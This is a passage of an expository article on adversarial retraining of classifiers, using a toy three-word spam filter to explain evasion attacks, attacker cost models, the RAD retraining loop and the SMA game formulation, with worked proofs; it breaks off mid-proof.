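# Adversarial retraining of classifiers with provable robustness guarantees

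## Evasion attacks and the idea of retraining

Adversarial retraining is a method for making a classifier harder to evade. A classifier here is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into two classes, such as spam and legitimate email. People who profit from a wrong answer change their inputs to get one. Spammers reword their messages, and *Adversarial classification* (2018) describes how a fraudster who learns that one huge transaction attracts attention can make many smaller ones instead. To anticipate such changes, the defender generates altered inputs, adds them to the training data with their true labels, retrains the classifier, and repeats the process against the new one. The theory of the method concerns what the defender can be sure of when the loop ends, and under what assumptions.

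### A spam filter in three words

Much of this literature uses spam as its running case, and a toy filter that looks for only three words is enough to show the parts. The filter first turns each email into a feature vector x, a list of numbers that describes it. Here the list has three entries, one each for "free", "pills" and "meeting", and an entry is 1 if the email contains the word and 0 if it does not. A score f(x) then measures how suspicious the email looks, say

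f(x) = 2·free + 2·pills − 4·meeting − 1.

The label is the sign of the score, g(x) = sgn(f(x)), where +1 means malicious and −1 means benign. An email with "free" and "pills" scores 3, so the filter blocks it. An email that contains only "meeting" scores −5 and goes through.

Training chooses the numbers in that formula, the parameters β. The hypothesis class is the set of all classifiers that training can choose from. Here it contains every weighted sum of the three features with every threshold. These are the linear classifiers, also called half-spaces because each one cuts the space of feature vectors in two with a flat boundary.

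To choose among them, training needs a loss, a penalty l(f(x), y) for giving the score f(x) to an input whose true label is y. The 0/1 loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), grows with the size of the error and also penalizes right answers that were close calls. Traditional learning algorithms, as Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, set out, commonly minimize the regularized empirical risk:

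L(β) = Σᵢ l(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + α‖β‖ₚᵖ.

The sum runs over the training examples. The second term, weighted by α, penalizes large parameters, which makes the learner less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data.

A low empirical risk is useful only because it usually goes with a low error on future emails. The usual argument for that link assumes future emails come from the same distribution as the training emails.

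### Evasion, poisoning and the sender who reacts

Suppose the pill seller adds the word "meeting" to the blocked email. The score drops from 3 to −1 and the email goes through, although it advertises the same pills. This is an evasion attack, in which the attacker leaves the training data unchanged but alters an input at test time, after training is over, so that the classifier mislabels it.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker instead corrupts the training data so that the defender learns a bad classifier. Li and Vorobeychik describe the boiling frog attack, a form of poisoning aimed at systems that retrain regularly on fresh data. The attacker adds contaminated examples, each too slightly abnormal to be noticed, which over time greatly shift what the system classifies as normal. The taxonomy in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published for the US standards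 institute NIST, separates evasion from poisoning. According to the OECD's summary, the taxonomy covers evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks for predictive AI. Everything that follows concerns evasion.

Evasion breaks the assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution. Data also drift for reasons unrelated to evasion, and some learning methods can follow that drift. But Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) pointed out in *Adversarial Classification* that these methods do not allow the drift to depend on the classifier itself. Spammers change their messages in response to the filter, so a different filter would have drawn different spam, and no sample collected beforehand can represent the spam that the next filter will receive.

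A defender can wait for the new spam, label it and retrain, but Li and Vorobeychik call this a weak solution because evasion is quick, while relearning requires people to label many emails. Crowdsourcing the labels also gives attackers a chance to poison the training data. A defender who generates the altered emails themselves avoids the wait and most of the labelling, since a variant of a known spam email is still spam.

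That last step is an assumption, and it does not always hold. Teo, Globerson and colleagues illustrated its limits in *Convex Learning with Invariances* (2007). A spammer can change "Viagra" to "V1agra" and keep the meaning, but one substitution and one insertion can also change it to "diagram". The defender therefore has to fix a perturbation set U(x), the variants of x that the attacker is allowed to submit, and keep it small enough that every variant has the same true label as x.

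Generating attacks once is not enough either, because the retrained filter can have weaknesses of its own. Suppose the defender adds the "free pills meeting" email to the training data, labelled as spam, and retraining moves the weight of "meeting" from −4 to −2. The new filter gives that email a score of 1 and blocks it. The seller then drops the word "free" and keeps "pills" and "meeting", which lowers the score to 2 − 2 − 1 = −1, and the email gets through.

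In a second round, the defender adds the "pills meeting" email as well. Suppose that retraining raises the weight of "pills" to 4. If the seller has to mention pills to sell any, the perturbation set of the original email contains just four messages, with or without "free" and with or without "meeting". Their scores under the latest filter run from 1 to 5, so the filter blocks them all. A legitimate email that contains "free" and "meeting" still scores −1 and gets through. In this example the loop stops after two rounds. It is much less clear whether it stops in general, and what is true of the classifier when it does.

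### From one reply to a loop

Dalvi and colleagues treated the problem as a game between a filter and a spammer, and mostly analysed one move by each. Their filter was naive Bayes, which adds up the evidence from each word separately. The spammer knows the filter completely and makes the changes that take the least effort to get an email through. The filter then calculates, for each incoming email, how likely it is that a spammer produced it by altering some other message.

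They tested this on a mailing-list collection with 481 spam emails and 2,412 legitimate ones. Ordinary naive Bayes missed 94 spam emails. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each email, it missed all 481. The countermeasure reduced the number missed to 93 without blocking any legitimate email. This result depends on the spammer behaving exactly as the filter's designers assumed, and in particular on the spammer believing that the filter is plain naive Bayes.

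They also ran the game for more rounds, but repetition alone did not make it settle, and the filter's performance alternated between two values. In each round the spammer fitted a model of the filter to that round's emails alone and added the words that looked most innocent. Those words then became common in spam and stopped looking innocent, so the spammer dropped them, and a round later they looked innocent again.

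Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied the attacker's side of the problem and dropped the assumption that the attacker can see inside the filter. Their attacker can only send test messages to see which get blocked. A cost function a(x) measures how much worse the message x is for the attacker than the ideal one. The goal is to find a message that gets through the filter at the minimal adversarial cost, min a(x) over all x with g(x) = −1.

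For linear filters on yes-or-no features, where every change costs the same, they proved that a polynomial number of test messages is enough to find an evasion at no more than twice the minimal cost. They tested the algorithm on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. When the attack chose its words from an English dictionary, it changed a median of 23 words to evade naive Bayes and 10 to evade a maximum entropy model, which is also a linear filter. The attacks took a median of 261,000 and 119,000 test messages respectively, a large number to send to one account, though they had not tried hard to reduce it. They closed by asking how well such attacks would work against a filter that its owner retrains often.

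Other researchers began to include attack inputs in training. Teo and colleagues defined a loss that evaluates the classifier on the worst permitted alteration of each training example. Their algorithm searches for that alteration under the current classifier and adds it to a working set if it violates the current solution by more than a tolerance. It then re-optimizes, and stops when a full pass adds nothing. On a public spam task, where the permitted alterations rescaled the counts of up to ten words, accuracy rose from 74.75% to 83.71%.

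This closely resembles retraining, and it came with a convergence rate. But the rate applies only to a particular solver for a particular convex loss, in which the attacker does as much damage as possible. It does not cover a defender who repeatedly retrains with an arbitrary learning algorithm, or an attacker with other aims.

For neural networks, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a fast way to make attack inputs. It computes how the loss changes with each pixel of an image and moves every pixel by a small fixed amount ε in the direction that raises the loss. They trained the network on an equal mix of original images and attack inputs, continually recomputing the attack inputs for the current network. On handwritten digits, the error rate on such inputs fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. This measures resistance to one quick attack,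 and a more thorough search might have found more errors. The paper does not prove that the procedure converges or what it achieves if it does.

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, did something similar for boosted trees, classifiers that add up the outputs of many small decision trees built one after another. Their training set had 11,876 images of handwritten 2s and 6s. Before building each new tree, they altered every image to try to fool the current model, changing at most 28 of its 784 pixels, and added the altered images to the training data with their correct labels. Over 1,000 rounds, the model was trained on more than 11 million altered images.

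Kantchelian and colleagues found that the retrained model was harder to evade by changing a few pixels than any other model they tried. But it became easier to evade than before under every other measure of change they used, such as small shifts spread over many pixels. Retraining makes a model more robust to the attacks used in training, but here it also made the model less robust to others. The researchers said they did not know whether the approach would succeed on all datasets.

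Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016) gave retraining its first theoretical guarantee in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*. Their algorithm, RAD ("Retraining with ADversarial examples"), keeps every attack input it adds and stops only when the attack search returns nothing new. They proved a bound on the training loss for the case where it does stop. The paper is a little unfair to earlier work when it describes the attack inputs of Goodfellow and colleagues as "essentially randomly chosen", because they are chosen using the gradient of the current network. The 2018 journal version makes the better criticism that earlier retraining loops were ad hoc and had no theoretical guarantees.

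### Four things that "guarantee" can mean

Researchers use the word "guarantee" for at least four different results about classifiers under attack, none of which implies all the others.

Li and colleagues proved an upper bound on the training loss after the attacker has replaced each malicious email with an altered one. The bound need not be low, so it can hold even when the filter is bad. RAD stops when the attack search finds only inputs that are already in the data, and the classifier may still get some of those inputs wrong, for instance because no classifier in the hypothesis class gets them all right.

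Such a bound also assumes that the loop has stopped, so a limit on the number of rounds has to be proved separately. With n yes-or-no features there are only 2ⁿ possible feature vectors, so a loop that adds a new one in every round must eventually stop. But one of the experiments by Li and colleagues used 2,000 word features, which makes this limit too large to be useful. When RAD did stop in their tests, it took between 5 and 20 rounds, an encouraging observation that they did not derive theoretically.

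Low robust risk on new inputs means that an email not in the training data is unlikely to have any misclassified variant in its perturbation set. This is closest to what the owner of a spam filter wants, but the training data alone cannot establish it. For example, after two rounds the toy filter blocked every permitted variant of the pill email. A different spammer then sends an email that contains "free" and neither of the other words. The filter scores it 1 and blocks it, but adding "meeting" lowers the score to −1 and the email goes through.

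Without an attacker, choosing the classifier in the class with the fewest training errors gives low error on new inputs, given enough examples and for a broad family of classes. With an attacker, the analogous rule can fail. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) describes how Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro solved this problem in 2019 with a learner that may return a classifier from outside the class. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that the best possible robust learner needs at most a constant factor more examples than the best ordinary learner. A retraining loop need not be the best possible learner, so this bound may not hold for it.

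A certificate is a proof that, for one input and one classifier, no variant in the perturbation set changes the label. Scoring all four variants of the pill email produced such a proof. For tree ensembles, Kantchelian and colleagues wrote an exact solver that finds the smallest change that flips the label of a given image. If that change is larger than the attacker is allowed to make, the image is safe. A certificate for one input does not apply to the next, and low robust risk is an average, so it does not show that any particular email is safe. Retraining can also make certificates harder to compute. When Kantchelian and colleagues ran their solver on the hardened trees, it had not finished after a day.

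## Adversarial risk and the model of the attacker

A filter that anticipates attacks needs a training loss that counts them. Li and colleagues define one with an attack oracle O(β, x), a procedure that takes the classifier's parameters β and an original input x and returns the input that the attacker would submit instead. The adversarial risk is the ordinary training loss after the oracle has replaced every malicious input:

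L_A(β; O) = Σ_{i: yᵢ=−1} l(f(xᵢ), −1) + Σ_{i: yᵢ=+1} l(f(O(β, xᵢ)), +1) + α‖β‖ₚᵖ.

Under the first toy filter, f(x) = 2·free + 2·pills − 4·meeting − 1, the email "free pills" scores 3 and has a hinge loss of 0. If the oracle returns "free pills meeting", which scores −1, the loss on that example becomes 2. This loss is much harder to minimize than the ordinary one because the parameters in the second sum determine both the score of an email and which email the attacker sends.

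The attacker model leaves benign inputs unchanged, although a legitimate sender whose email keeps bouncing may also reword it. Research on strategic classification lets everyone react to the classifier, such as all the applicants for a loan. Vorobeychik writes in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning* that this problem has essentially the same mathematical structure as evasion. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) points out that such changes harm the learner only when they come from people who should get the unfavourable label. When a deserving applicant changes the decision, the new decision is correct. Assuming that benign emails stay unchanged can therefore overstate how many of them the filter will block, but it does not hide any errors.

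### Own costs and worst cases

Much of the current literature uses similar terms for a different quantity. In *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025), the adversarial classification risk assigns a loss of 1 whenever an allowed change can move a point into the opposite class. This is a worst-case loss, the maximum of l(f(x′), y) over all variants x′ in the perturbation set U(x). Defining it requires assumptions about what the attacker can do, but not about the attacker's goals.

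An attacker who makes as few changes as possible does not necessarily maximize the defender's loss. Suppose again that the seller must keep the word "pills". The four possible emails then score 3 ("free pills"), 1 ("pills"), −1 ("free pills meeting") and −3 ("pills meeting"). A seller who wants to change as little as possible only adds "meeting", for a hinge loss of 2. The worst case is "pills meeting", with a hinge loss of 4. It requires the seller to drop "free" as well, which gains the seller nothing because the email already gets through with "meeting" added.

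Under the 0/1 loss, both emails count as one error, so the two approaches agree about malicious inputs if the attacker evades whenever an allowed variant makes it possible. They differ when the loss depends on the score, or when the attacker forgoes an available evasion because it is too costly. For example, with continuous features, a cost-minimizing attacker moves an input exactly to the decision boundary. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) observes that every input that moves then has a score of zero and a hinge loss of one, however much further the attacker could have moved it.

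*Adversaries With Incentives* (2024) argues that training against the worst case makes models unnecessarily conservative, and proposes modelling opponents as people who pursue their own goals. Li and Vorobeychik make the same objection, particularly for losses that lie above the 0/1 loss, such as the hinge loss. But a defender who models an attacker's goals can get them wrong, and a low adversarial risk for the wrong oracle may be of little use. The supplement to Li and colleagues' paper also includes an attacker who lowers the score as far as a fixed budget allows, which is the worst case for the hinge loss.

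### Where the attacker starts

An oracle that penalizes changes must measure them from a starting point. Li and Vorobeychik use the malicious training inputs as starting points. They treat each one as the "ideal instance" of a separate attacker, which is the message that attacker would send if there were no filter.

This assumption is doubtful for spam. Lowd and Meek note that senders of junk email often disguise their messages with unrelated words, sentences or whole paragraphs that look legitimate. A collection of real spam will therefore contain messages that people wrote to get past an earlier filter.

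The toy example shows how the assumption can add attacks that nobody would make and leave out likely ones. Suppose the seller's real ideal is "free pills" and the seller will accept at most one changed word, but the defender has only collected the disguised version, "free pills meeting". The email "pills meeting" is one change from the collected email, so the oracle may return it, although the seller would reject it because it is two changes from the real ideal. The email "pills" is one change from the real ideal but two from the collected email, so the oracle never returns it.

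### Two models of what the attacker wants

Li and Vorobeychik formulate two versions of the oracle. In the budget model, the attacker looks for the cheapest email that gets through:

minimize c(x′, xᵢ) over all x′ with g(x′) = −1, subject to c(x′, xᵢ) ≤ B.

Here c is the cost of turning xᵢ into x′, and B is the attacker's budget, the highest cost they will accept. If no email within the budget gets through, the attacker sends xᵢ unchanged. An exact solver for this problem is a perfect attack oracle for the perturbation set of all emails within the budget. It finds a misclassified variant whenever one exists and otherwise confirms that none exists.

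In the trade-off model, the attacker also cares how benign the email looks:

minimize T(x) = min{0, f(x)} + c(x, xᵢ).

The first term is 0 as long as the filter blocks the email, so a change that fails to get it through adds cost without any gain. Once the email crosses the boundary, every further drop in its score is a gain for the attacker. The cost must be zero for the original email xᵢ and positive for every other, and it must be strictly convex and grow with the distance from xᵢ. If the filter blocks xᵢ, leaving it unchanged gives T(xᵢ) = 0, so the attacker benefits from evasion only if the new email's score is below zero by more than the cost of the change.

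The two attackers can respond differently to the same filter. Let the cost be the squared distance between feature vectors, which for yes-or-no features is the number of changed words. With a budget of at least 1, the budget attacker sends "free pills meeting". For the trade-off attacker, that email gives T = −1 + 1 = 0, which is no better than leaving the original unchanged. Sending "pills meeting" gives T = −3 + 2 = −1, so this attacker makes both changes.

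Without the rule that "pills" has to stay, the trade-off attacker would send the email "meeting", which scores −5 and costs 3, so T = −2, the lowest value available. This is an odd choice for a spammer, because the email is harmless and sells nothing. Only the cost function can account for what a message is for, and counting words captures very little of that.

The trade-off model also depends on the scale of the score. If a defender doubles every weight and the threshold, the filter's labels stay the same, but in the model each evasion becomes worth twice as much to the attacker. This change would make no difference to a spammer who only wants the email delivered.

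Both models assume that the attacker knows the classifier, including its scores. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, give a reason to take this assumption seriously by proving that if a defender can efficiently learn classifiers from some class, an attacker can efficiently reconstruct the one in use. The attacker collects inputs with the labels that the classifier gives them, then runs the same learning algorithm. Because the defender's classifier belongs to the class and fits those labels perfectly, the algorithm learns a close approximation of it. However, the proof guarantees agreement only on inputs from the usual distribution. Emails written to evade the classifier may be quite unlike those inputs, so the copy can label them differently from the original.

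### The relaxation and the attacks it invents

The function T is not convex, so a search can get stuck at a point that is not the best one. Li and Vorobeychik therefore minimize an upper bound on it:

Q(x) = f(x) + c(x, xᵢ).

If the filter already passes xᵢ, the oracle returns xᵢ. Otherwise it minimizes Q and returns the resulting email if its score is negative, or xᵢ if not. When f is convex and the features are continuous, Q is strictly convex, so it has a single minimum, which standard methods find in polynomial time.

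Lemma 4.1 in their paper shows that nothing is lost when evasion is worthwhile. Let x* minimize T, let x̄ minimize Q, and suppose that f(x*) < 0 and that staying at xᵢ is not optimal. Then Q(x̄) = Q(x*), and x̄ gets through the filter. The supplement of the 2016 version gives the proof, which takes three steps:

1. Since f(x*) is negative, min{0, f(x*)} = f(x*), and so T(x*) = Q(x*).
2. Since x̄ minimizes Q, Q(x̄) ≤ Q(x*). Since x* minimizes T, and T never exceeds Q, T(x*) ≤ T(x̄) ≤ Q(x̄). The two ends of this chain are equal by step 1, so Q(x̄) = Q(x*).
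3. Staying put gives T(xᵢ) ≤ 0 and is not optimal, so T(x*) < 0 and therefore Q(x̄) < 0. The cost is never negative, so f(x̄) must be.

If Q has only one minimum, it follows that x̄ = x*, and the oracle returns exactly the attack that the attacker would choose.

The lemma does not cover the case where the cost of evasion exceeds the gain. Li and Vorobeychik remark that, in the convex case, the oracle then returns xᵢ, but a counterexample with one feature shows that this is wrong. Suppose f(x) = x, the original input is xᵢ = 1, and the cost is c = (x − 1)²/3, which satisfies all their conditions. The derivative of Q is 1 + 2(x − 1)/3, which is zero at x = −0.5. The score there is negative, so the oracle returns −0.5 as an evasion. But the cost of the change is 0.75 and the gain is 0.5, so Q = 0.25. The true attacker leaves xᵢ unchanged, because that gives T = 0.

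The error arises because Q rewards the attacker for lowering the score from 1 to 0, even though the filter blocks the input throughout that range. Whether this matters depends on the constant in the cost, which is 3 here. If we replace it with a general number k, the minimum of Q lies at 1 − k/2, where Q = 1 − k/4. When k is below 2, the cost of changing the input is too high for either the oracle or the true attacker to change it. When k is above 4, both change it, and they agree. When k is between 2 and 4, the oracle returns an attack that the true attacker would reject.

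If the oracle finds the minimum of Q, the mistake always makes the filter look more vulnerable than it is. A later proof by Li and Vorobeychik needs only the weaker property that the relaxed solution can overestimate the filter's mistakes. To fix the mistake, the oracle should return x̄ only if Q(x̄) < 0. By step 3 of the proof, this condition holds whenever the attacker gains from evasion, and if it holds, x̄ is better for the attacker than leaving the input unchanged.

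Geary, Gao and Gouk (2025), in *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers*, found a related problem in strategic classification. Their agents want the label +1 instead of −1, a gain of 2, so no rational agent accepts a cost above 2 to get it. Replacing the label with the score removes that limit. On a two-dimensional test set, some points then moved needlessly far past the boundary, while others did not move at all even though they could have crossed it at a cost slightly below 2. Lemma 4.1 rules out the second error for the trade-off attacker, but only because that attacker values the score itself.

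Their remedy first checks every computed response and restores the original input if the change fails or costs too much. Their later paper, *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (Geary, Gao and Gouk, 2026), keeps this check and restates the agent's problem as finding the cheapest change that earns the favourable label for less than 2, which is the budget model with a budget of 2. The choice of search method had a large effect on some models. For one type of neural network with ordinary training on credit data, the score-based search changed the decision for 26.6% of the data points, and the restated search changed it for 79.8%. Because of the check, a fully rational agent could also have changed all of those decisions.

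### When one word can replace another

Lowd and Meek measure the attacker's cost by adding up the changed features, each weighted by its importance to the attacker, aᵢ. The name of the product, for instance, should have a higher weight than most other words. Replacing "money" with "cash" counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, though the message has hardly changed.

Li and Vorobeychik (2014), in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, changed the cost function to allow for such swaps. Each feature i has a class Fᵢ of features that can stand in for it, such as synonyms or misspellings. The cost becomes

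c(x′, x) = Σᵢ min aᵢ·|x′ⱼ − xᵢ|, with the minimum over those j in Fᵢ for which x′ⱼ ≠ xⱼ.

If "cash" replaces "money", the old value of "money" can be compared with the new value of "cash" in the term for "money". Both are 1, so the term is zero. The term for "cash" is also zero, because the old value of "cash" and the new value of "money" are both 0, so the swap counts as no change. Adding "cash" while keeping "money" still counts as one change, because the formula exempts only substitutions.

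In experiments on the Enron email collection, attacks scored considerably lower under this cost function, and lower still with larger classes of substitutes. A spammer with a fixed budget can therefore evade the filter more often than one would expect from a simple word count. The effect is strongest when the filter uses few words. Engineers normally use fewer features to avoid fitting chance patterns, but each discarded word is a possible substitute that the filter does not check. The number of features that minimized the error was usually higher with attackers than without them.

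Li and Vorobeychik tried merging each class of interchangeable words into a single feature, so that the filter only registers whether any word in the class is present. This often beat more elaborate methods on the Enron emails but did relatively poorly on another spam collection. Free swaps also conflict with the trade-off model's condition that every email other than the original has a positive cost. If swaps are free, several emails can be equally good for the attacker, so the oracle's answer may no longer be unique.

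### How hard it is to find the best evasion

With yes-or-no features, the attacker must choose a combination of words, and the number of combinations doubles with each word. Li and Vorobeychik state that the evasion problem is NP-hard even for linear classifiers, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. However, the difficulty depends on what the attacker knows.

Lowd and Meek's proof concerns an attacker who is still learning about the filter. They asked whether any two emails differ only in a given word and get different labels. Suppose that the other words have whole-number weights, the threshold is a whole number t, and the given word has a weight between 0 and 1. This word can then change a label only if the weights of some set of other words add up to exactly t. Finding such a set is the subset sum problem, which is NP-hard.

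An attacker who knows the weights of a linear filter can easily find the best attack if every change carries the same penalty. The attacker makes the most helpful changes first and stops once the email gets through, which is how Lowd and Meek computed the optimum in their experiments. If the penalties differ, the attacker has to find the set of changes that gets the email through with the smallest total penalty. This is a form of the knapsack problem and is again NP-hard. Non-linear classifiers make the problem harder still because the effect of one word can depend on the others.

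For attackers who can only send test messages, Lowd and Meek's algorithm starts from a legitimate email and works back towards the ideal spam. It undoes any single change that is unnecessary, and replaces two changes with one new change where it can. It stops when neither step leaves an email that gets through. The final email's cost is at most twice the minimum.

Suppose the best attack needs m changes and the algorithm has stopped with more than 2m. At least one change in the best attack must then provide at least 1/m of the required drop in score. If every pair of the algorithm's changes provided that much, m pairs would be enough, and the algorithm could have undone one of the remaining changes. So some pair provides less, and the algorithm could have replaced it with the single better change instead of stopping. The full proof also deals with changes that both attacks share. In practice,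 the median attack made 14% more changes than the optimum against one filter and 17% more against the other, and no attack made over 50% more.

Li and Vorobeychik say the bound also covers weighted costs, but Lowd and Meek proved it only for linear filters with equal costs. The factor of two can matter when the attacker has a budget. If the attacker will make at most 15 changes and the algorithm finds an attack with 20, the oracle reports that the attacker gives up, though an attack with 10 changes may exist.

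For other classifiers and cost functions, Li and colleagues use a local search that they call coordinate greedy. It starts from the original email, picks a feature at random and sets it to the value that minimizes Q. It repeats this with another feature until progress becomes negligible. For continuous features, it instead takes a small step in the direction that lowers Q. If the final email still has a score of zero or more, the oracle returns the original. The search only has to evaluate Q, so it can be used without knowledge of the classifier's structure.

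The stopping rule printed in the paper compares the logarithms of successive values of Q. By Lemma 4.1, Q is negative at the optimum whenever the attacker gains by evading, and a negative number has no real logarithm, so a working implementation needs a different rule.

Changing one feature at a time can also miss attacks that need several changes together. If a filter lowers the score only when "meeting" and "agenda" both appear, adding either word alone is penalized without lowering the score, so the search never adds both. Starting the search from several random emails makes such a miss less likely. Weak searches over yes-or-no features have misled defenders in practice. *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (2025) examined a malware detector that 15 gradient-based attacks had evaded in fewer than 17% of cases. A search built for yes-or-no features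 succeeded in 94.56% of cases with no limit on the number of changes, and in 36.34% when it changed fewer than ten features.

### Minimizing adversarial risk directly

Given an oracle, the defender wants the parameters with the lowest adversarial risk. This is a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to a filter by publishing it and each spammer then picks the best reply. The defender has to anticipate all the replies when choosing the parameters, so evaluating each candidate filter requires solving a separate optimization problem for every spammer.

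Li and Vorobeychik solve the game with SMA, the "Stackelberg game multi-adversary model", which they introduced in 2014 and extended in 2018. SMA applies to linear filters with the hinge loss and a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. It turns the game into a mixed-integer linear program, which has a linear objective, linear constraints and some variables that must be whole numbers. General-purpose solvers exist for such programs.

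The program works with a list of candidate attack emails. For each candidate a, a variable r(a) is 1 if the filter lets a through and 0 if it does not. For each attacker i, a variable z(a, i) is 1 if this attacker chooses a, and exactly one candidate gets a 1. In the budget model, the following constraint has to hold for every candidate a′:

cost of i's choice ≤ c(a′, xᵢ) + M·(1 − r(a′)).

M is a very large number. If a′ gets through the filter, the last term is zero and the attacker's chosen email may not cost more than a′. If the filter blocks a′, the right-hand side is so large that the constraint has no effect. If the chosen email's cost exceeds the budget, the program substitutes the original xᵢ.

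The score of the chosen email is a product of two unknowns, the choice z and the weights β, and a linear program cannot contain such products. Because z is either 0 or 1, we can replace each product z·βⱼ with a new variable m that satisfies four inequalities, −Mz ≤ m ≤ Mz and βⱼ − M(1 − z) ≤ m ≤ βⱼ + M(1 − z). The first pair forces m to be 0 when z = 0, and the second pair forces m to equal βⱼ when z = 1.

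The 2018 version of the program, as printed, contains two errors. The two hinge losses have the wrong signs, so they reward positive scores for benign email. The program also does not require the attacker's chosen email to get through the filter. A solver minimizing the defender's loss could therefore assign the attacker an email that takes little effort to produce but that the filter blocks, making the filter look safer than it is. Adding the constraint z(a, i) ≤ r(a) would prevent this, together with an option for the attacker to keep the original email when the filter blocks every candidate.

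A complete list of candidates would contain every possible email, and there may be thousands of attackers. SMA reduces the number of attackers by grouping similar malicious emails into 100 clusters and treating the average of each as one attacker. It keeps the list of candidates short by using constraint generation. It starts with a few random candidates, solves the program, and computes each attacker's best reply to the resulting filter. It then adds those replies to the list and repeats the process until the list stops changing.

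The final filter may not be the best possible one, despite the word "exact" in the 2018 paper. The 2014 paper more cautiously described the outcome as a locally optimal solution. The clusters and the attack search, a variant of Lowd and Meek's algorithm, are both approximations. Even with perfect replies, a problem would remain because these attackers do not maximize the defender's loss. Suppose the list contains "pills meeting" but lacks "free pills meeting", which the attacker would prefer. For the first toy filter, the program then uses a hinge loss of 4, although the true attacker would cause a loss of 2. It can therefore reject a good filter and never correct the error, because it computes replies only to the filters it selects.

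In tests on three datasets, SMA had clearly lower error under attack than a standard linear classifier and two versions of an earlier game-theoretic method. The filters also spread their weight over more words as the attackers became stronger. That makes sense if spammers can swap words, since a filter that relies on a few words is easy to evade.

The drawback is that the program becomes large, because it needs a variable m for every combination of candidate, attacker and feature. With 50 candidates, 100 attackers and 30 features, that makes 150,000 variables, plus 5,000 yes-or-no variables. With 2,000 features, there would be 10 million of the former, and more features also allow more distinct attacks, which lengthens the list. The time to solve a mixed-integer program can grow exponentially with the number of yes-or-no variables, and SMA has to solve a larger program in every round. Li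 and colleagues put SMA's limit at 10 to 30 features, and the 2018 paper puts it at "dozens".

Other researchers have tried to avoid solving the program. When the score and the cost are smooth functions, Geary and colleagues calculate how the attacker's response changes with the weights and include that effect in the gradient during training. This works for neural networks, and their models were more accurate under strategic behaviour on several common datasets. But gradient descent can stop at a local optimum, and the presence or absence of a word is not a smooth quantity. RAD does not use the program and leaves the learning algorithm unchanged, so it can handle thousands of features.

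## The retraining loop and the bound it minimizes

RAD splits the defender's problem into two easier ones and alternates between them. One is to train an ordinary classifier on fixed data, and the other is to find attacks on a fixed classifier. For every malicious training email xᵢ, RAD keeps a set Nᵢ of the attack emails that the oracle has returned so far. The sets start out empty. In the form that Li and Vorobeychik printed in 2018, a round goes as follows:

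1. Train a classifier on the original data plus all the emails in the sets Nᵢ, with the label "malicious" on every added email.
2. For each malicious original xᵢ, call the oracle to get the attacker's reply O(β, xᵢ) to the new classifier.
3. Add the reply to Nᵢ if the set does not already contain it.
4. If no set has grown, stop and return the classifier from step 1. Otherwise begin another round.

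The training step can use any learning algorithm because its input is a larger but otherwise ordinary dataset. SMA, by contrast, works only with linear filters.

Each attack starts from the original email, not from an earlier attack. Otherwise a spammer limited to six changes could make six more in every round, and the loop would train the classifier against emails with more changes than the spammer is allowed.

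The 2016 version of RAD attacks before it retrains, so it trains once more after the attack search finds nothing new. The data have not changed, so a deterministic training algorithm will produce the same classifier again. But a neural network trained from random initial weights may differ, and the defender then deploys a classifier that the oracle never attacked. The 2018 version avoids this by returning the classifier for which the search found nothing new.

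The printed algorithm can also run one more round than it needs. When evasion is impossible or its cost is too high, the oracle returns xᵢ itself. Since Nᵢ starts out empty, the loop then stores a second copy of xᵢ and runs again. Li and Vorobeychik's verbal description of the loop avoids this extra round by adding only emails that evade the classifier and are new to the data.

### The loop on one feature

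Suppose a filter uses only the number of suspicious words in an email, from 0 to 10. The training data contain one legitimate email with a count of 0 and one spam email with a count of 10. Training places the threshold midway between the highest legitimate count and the lowest spam count, and the filter blocks every email at or above the threshold. The spammer removes the fewest suspicious words needed to get the email through, provided that number is within the budget C.

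With C = 6, the first threshold is 5. The lowest-cost email that gets through has a count of 4 and a cost of 6, which is exactly the spammer's limit. RAD adds an email with a count of 4 to the data as spam, and retraining moves the threshold to 2. The spammer would now need a count of 1 to get through, at a cost of 9. That exceeds the limit, so the spammer sends the original email, the filter blocks it, and RAD stops. The final filter makes no errors on the training data, with or without the attacker.

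With C = 10, the first two rounds set the same thresholds, but the spammer can send the email with a count of 1. RAD adds that email, and the threshold drops to 0.5. The spammer then removes all ten words, which lowers the count to 0, the same as the legitimate email's. Because the two emails have the same feature vector, every threshold misclassifies one of them.

RAD stops here too, and the filter it returns depends on how training handles the tie. If the midway rule puts the threshold at 0, the filter blocks everything, including the legitimate email, so the spammer cannot evade it. If training leaves the threshold at 0.5, the oracle returns 0 again, the loop stops because this email is already stored, and the filter lets the spam through. Under the 0/1 loss, both filters have an adversarial risk of 1.

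### The bound and its proof

The augmented loss is the ordinary regularized training loss on the original data together with everything the loop has added:

L_N(β) = Σ_{i: yᵢ=−1} l(f(xᵢ), −1) + Σ_{i: yᵢ=+1} Σ_{x ∈ Nᵢ∪{xᵢ}} l(f(x), +1) + α‖β‖ₚᵖ.

The sets Nᵢ are those that RAD holds when it stops. Let L*_A be the lowest adversarial risk that any classifier in the hypothesis class can achieve against the oracle O, that is, the minimum of L_A(β; O) over all β. The main theoretical result about RAD, Proposition 6.1 in the 2018 paper, is that if the loop stops, then

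L*_A ≤ L_N(β) for every β.

The proof is short. Let β̄ stand for the classifier that RAD returns.

1. Training chose β̄ to minimize the augmented loss, and the data have not changed since. So L_N(β) ≥ L_N(β̄) for every β.
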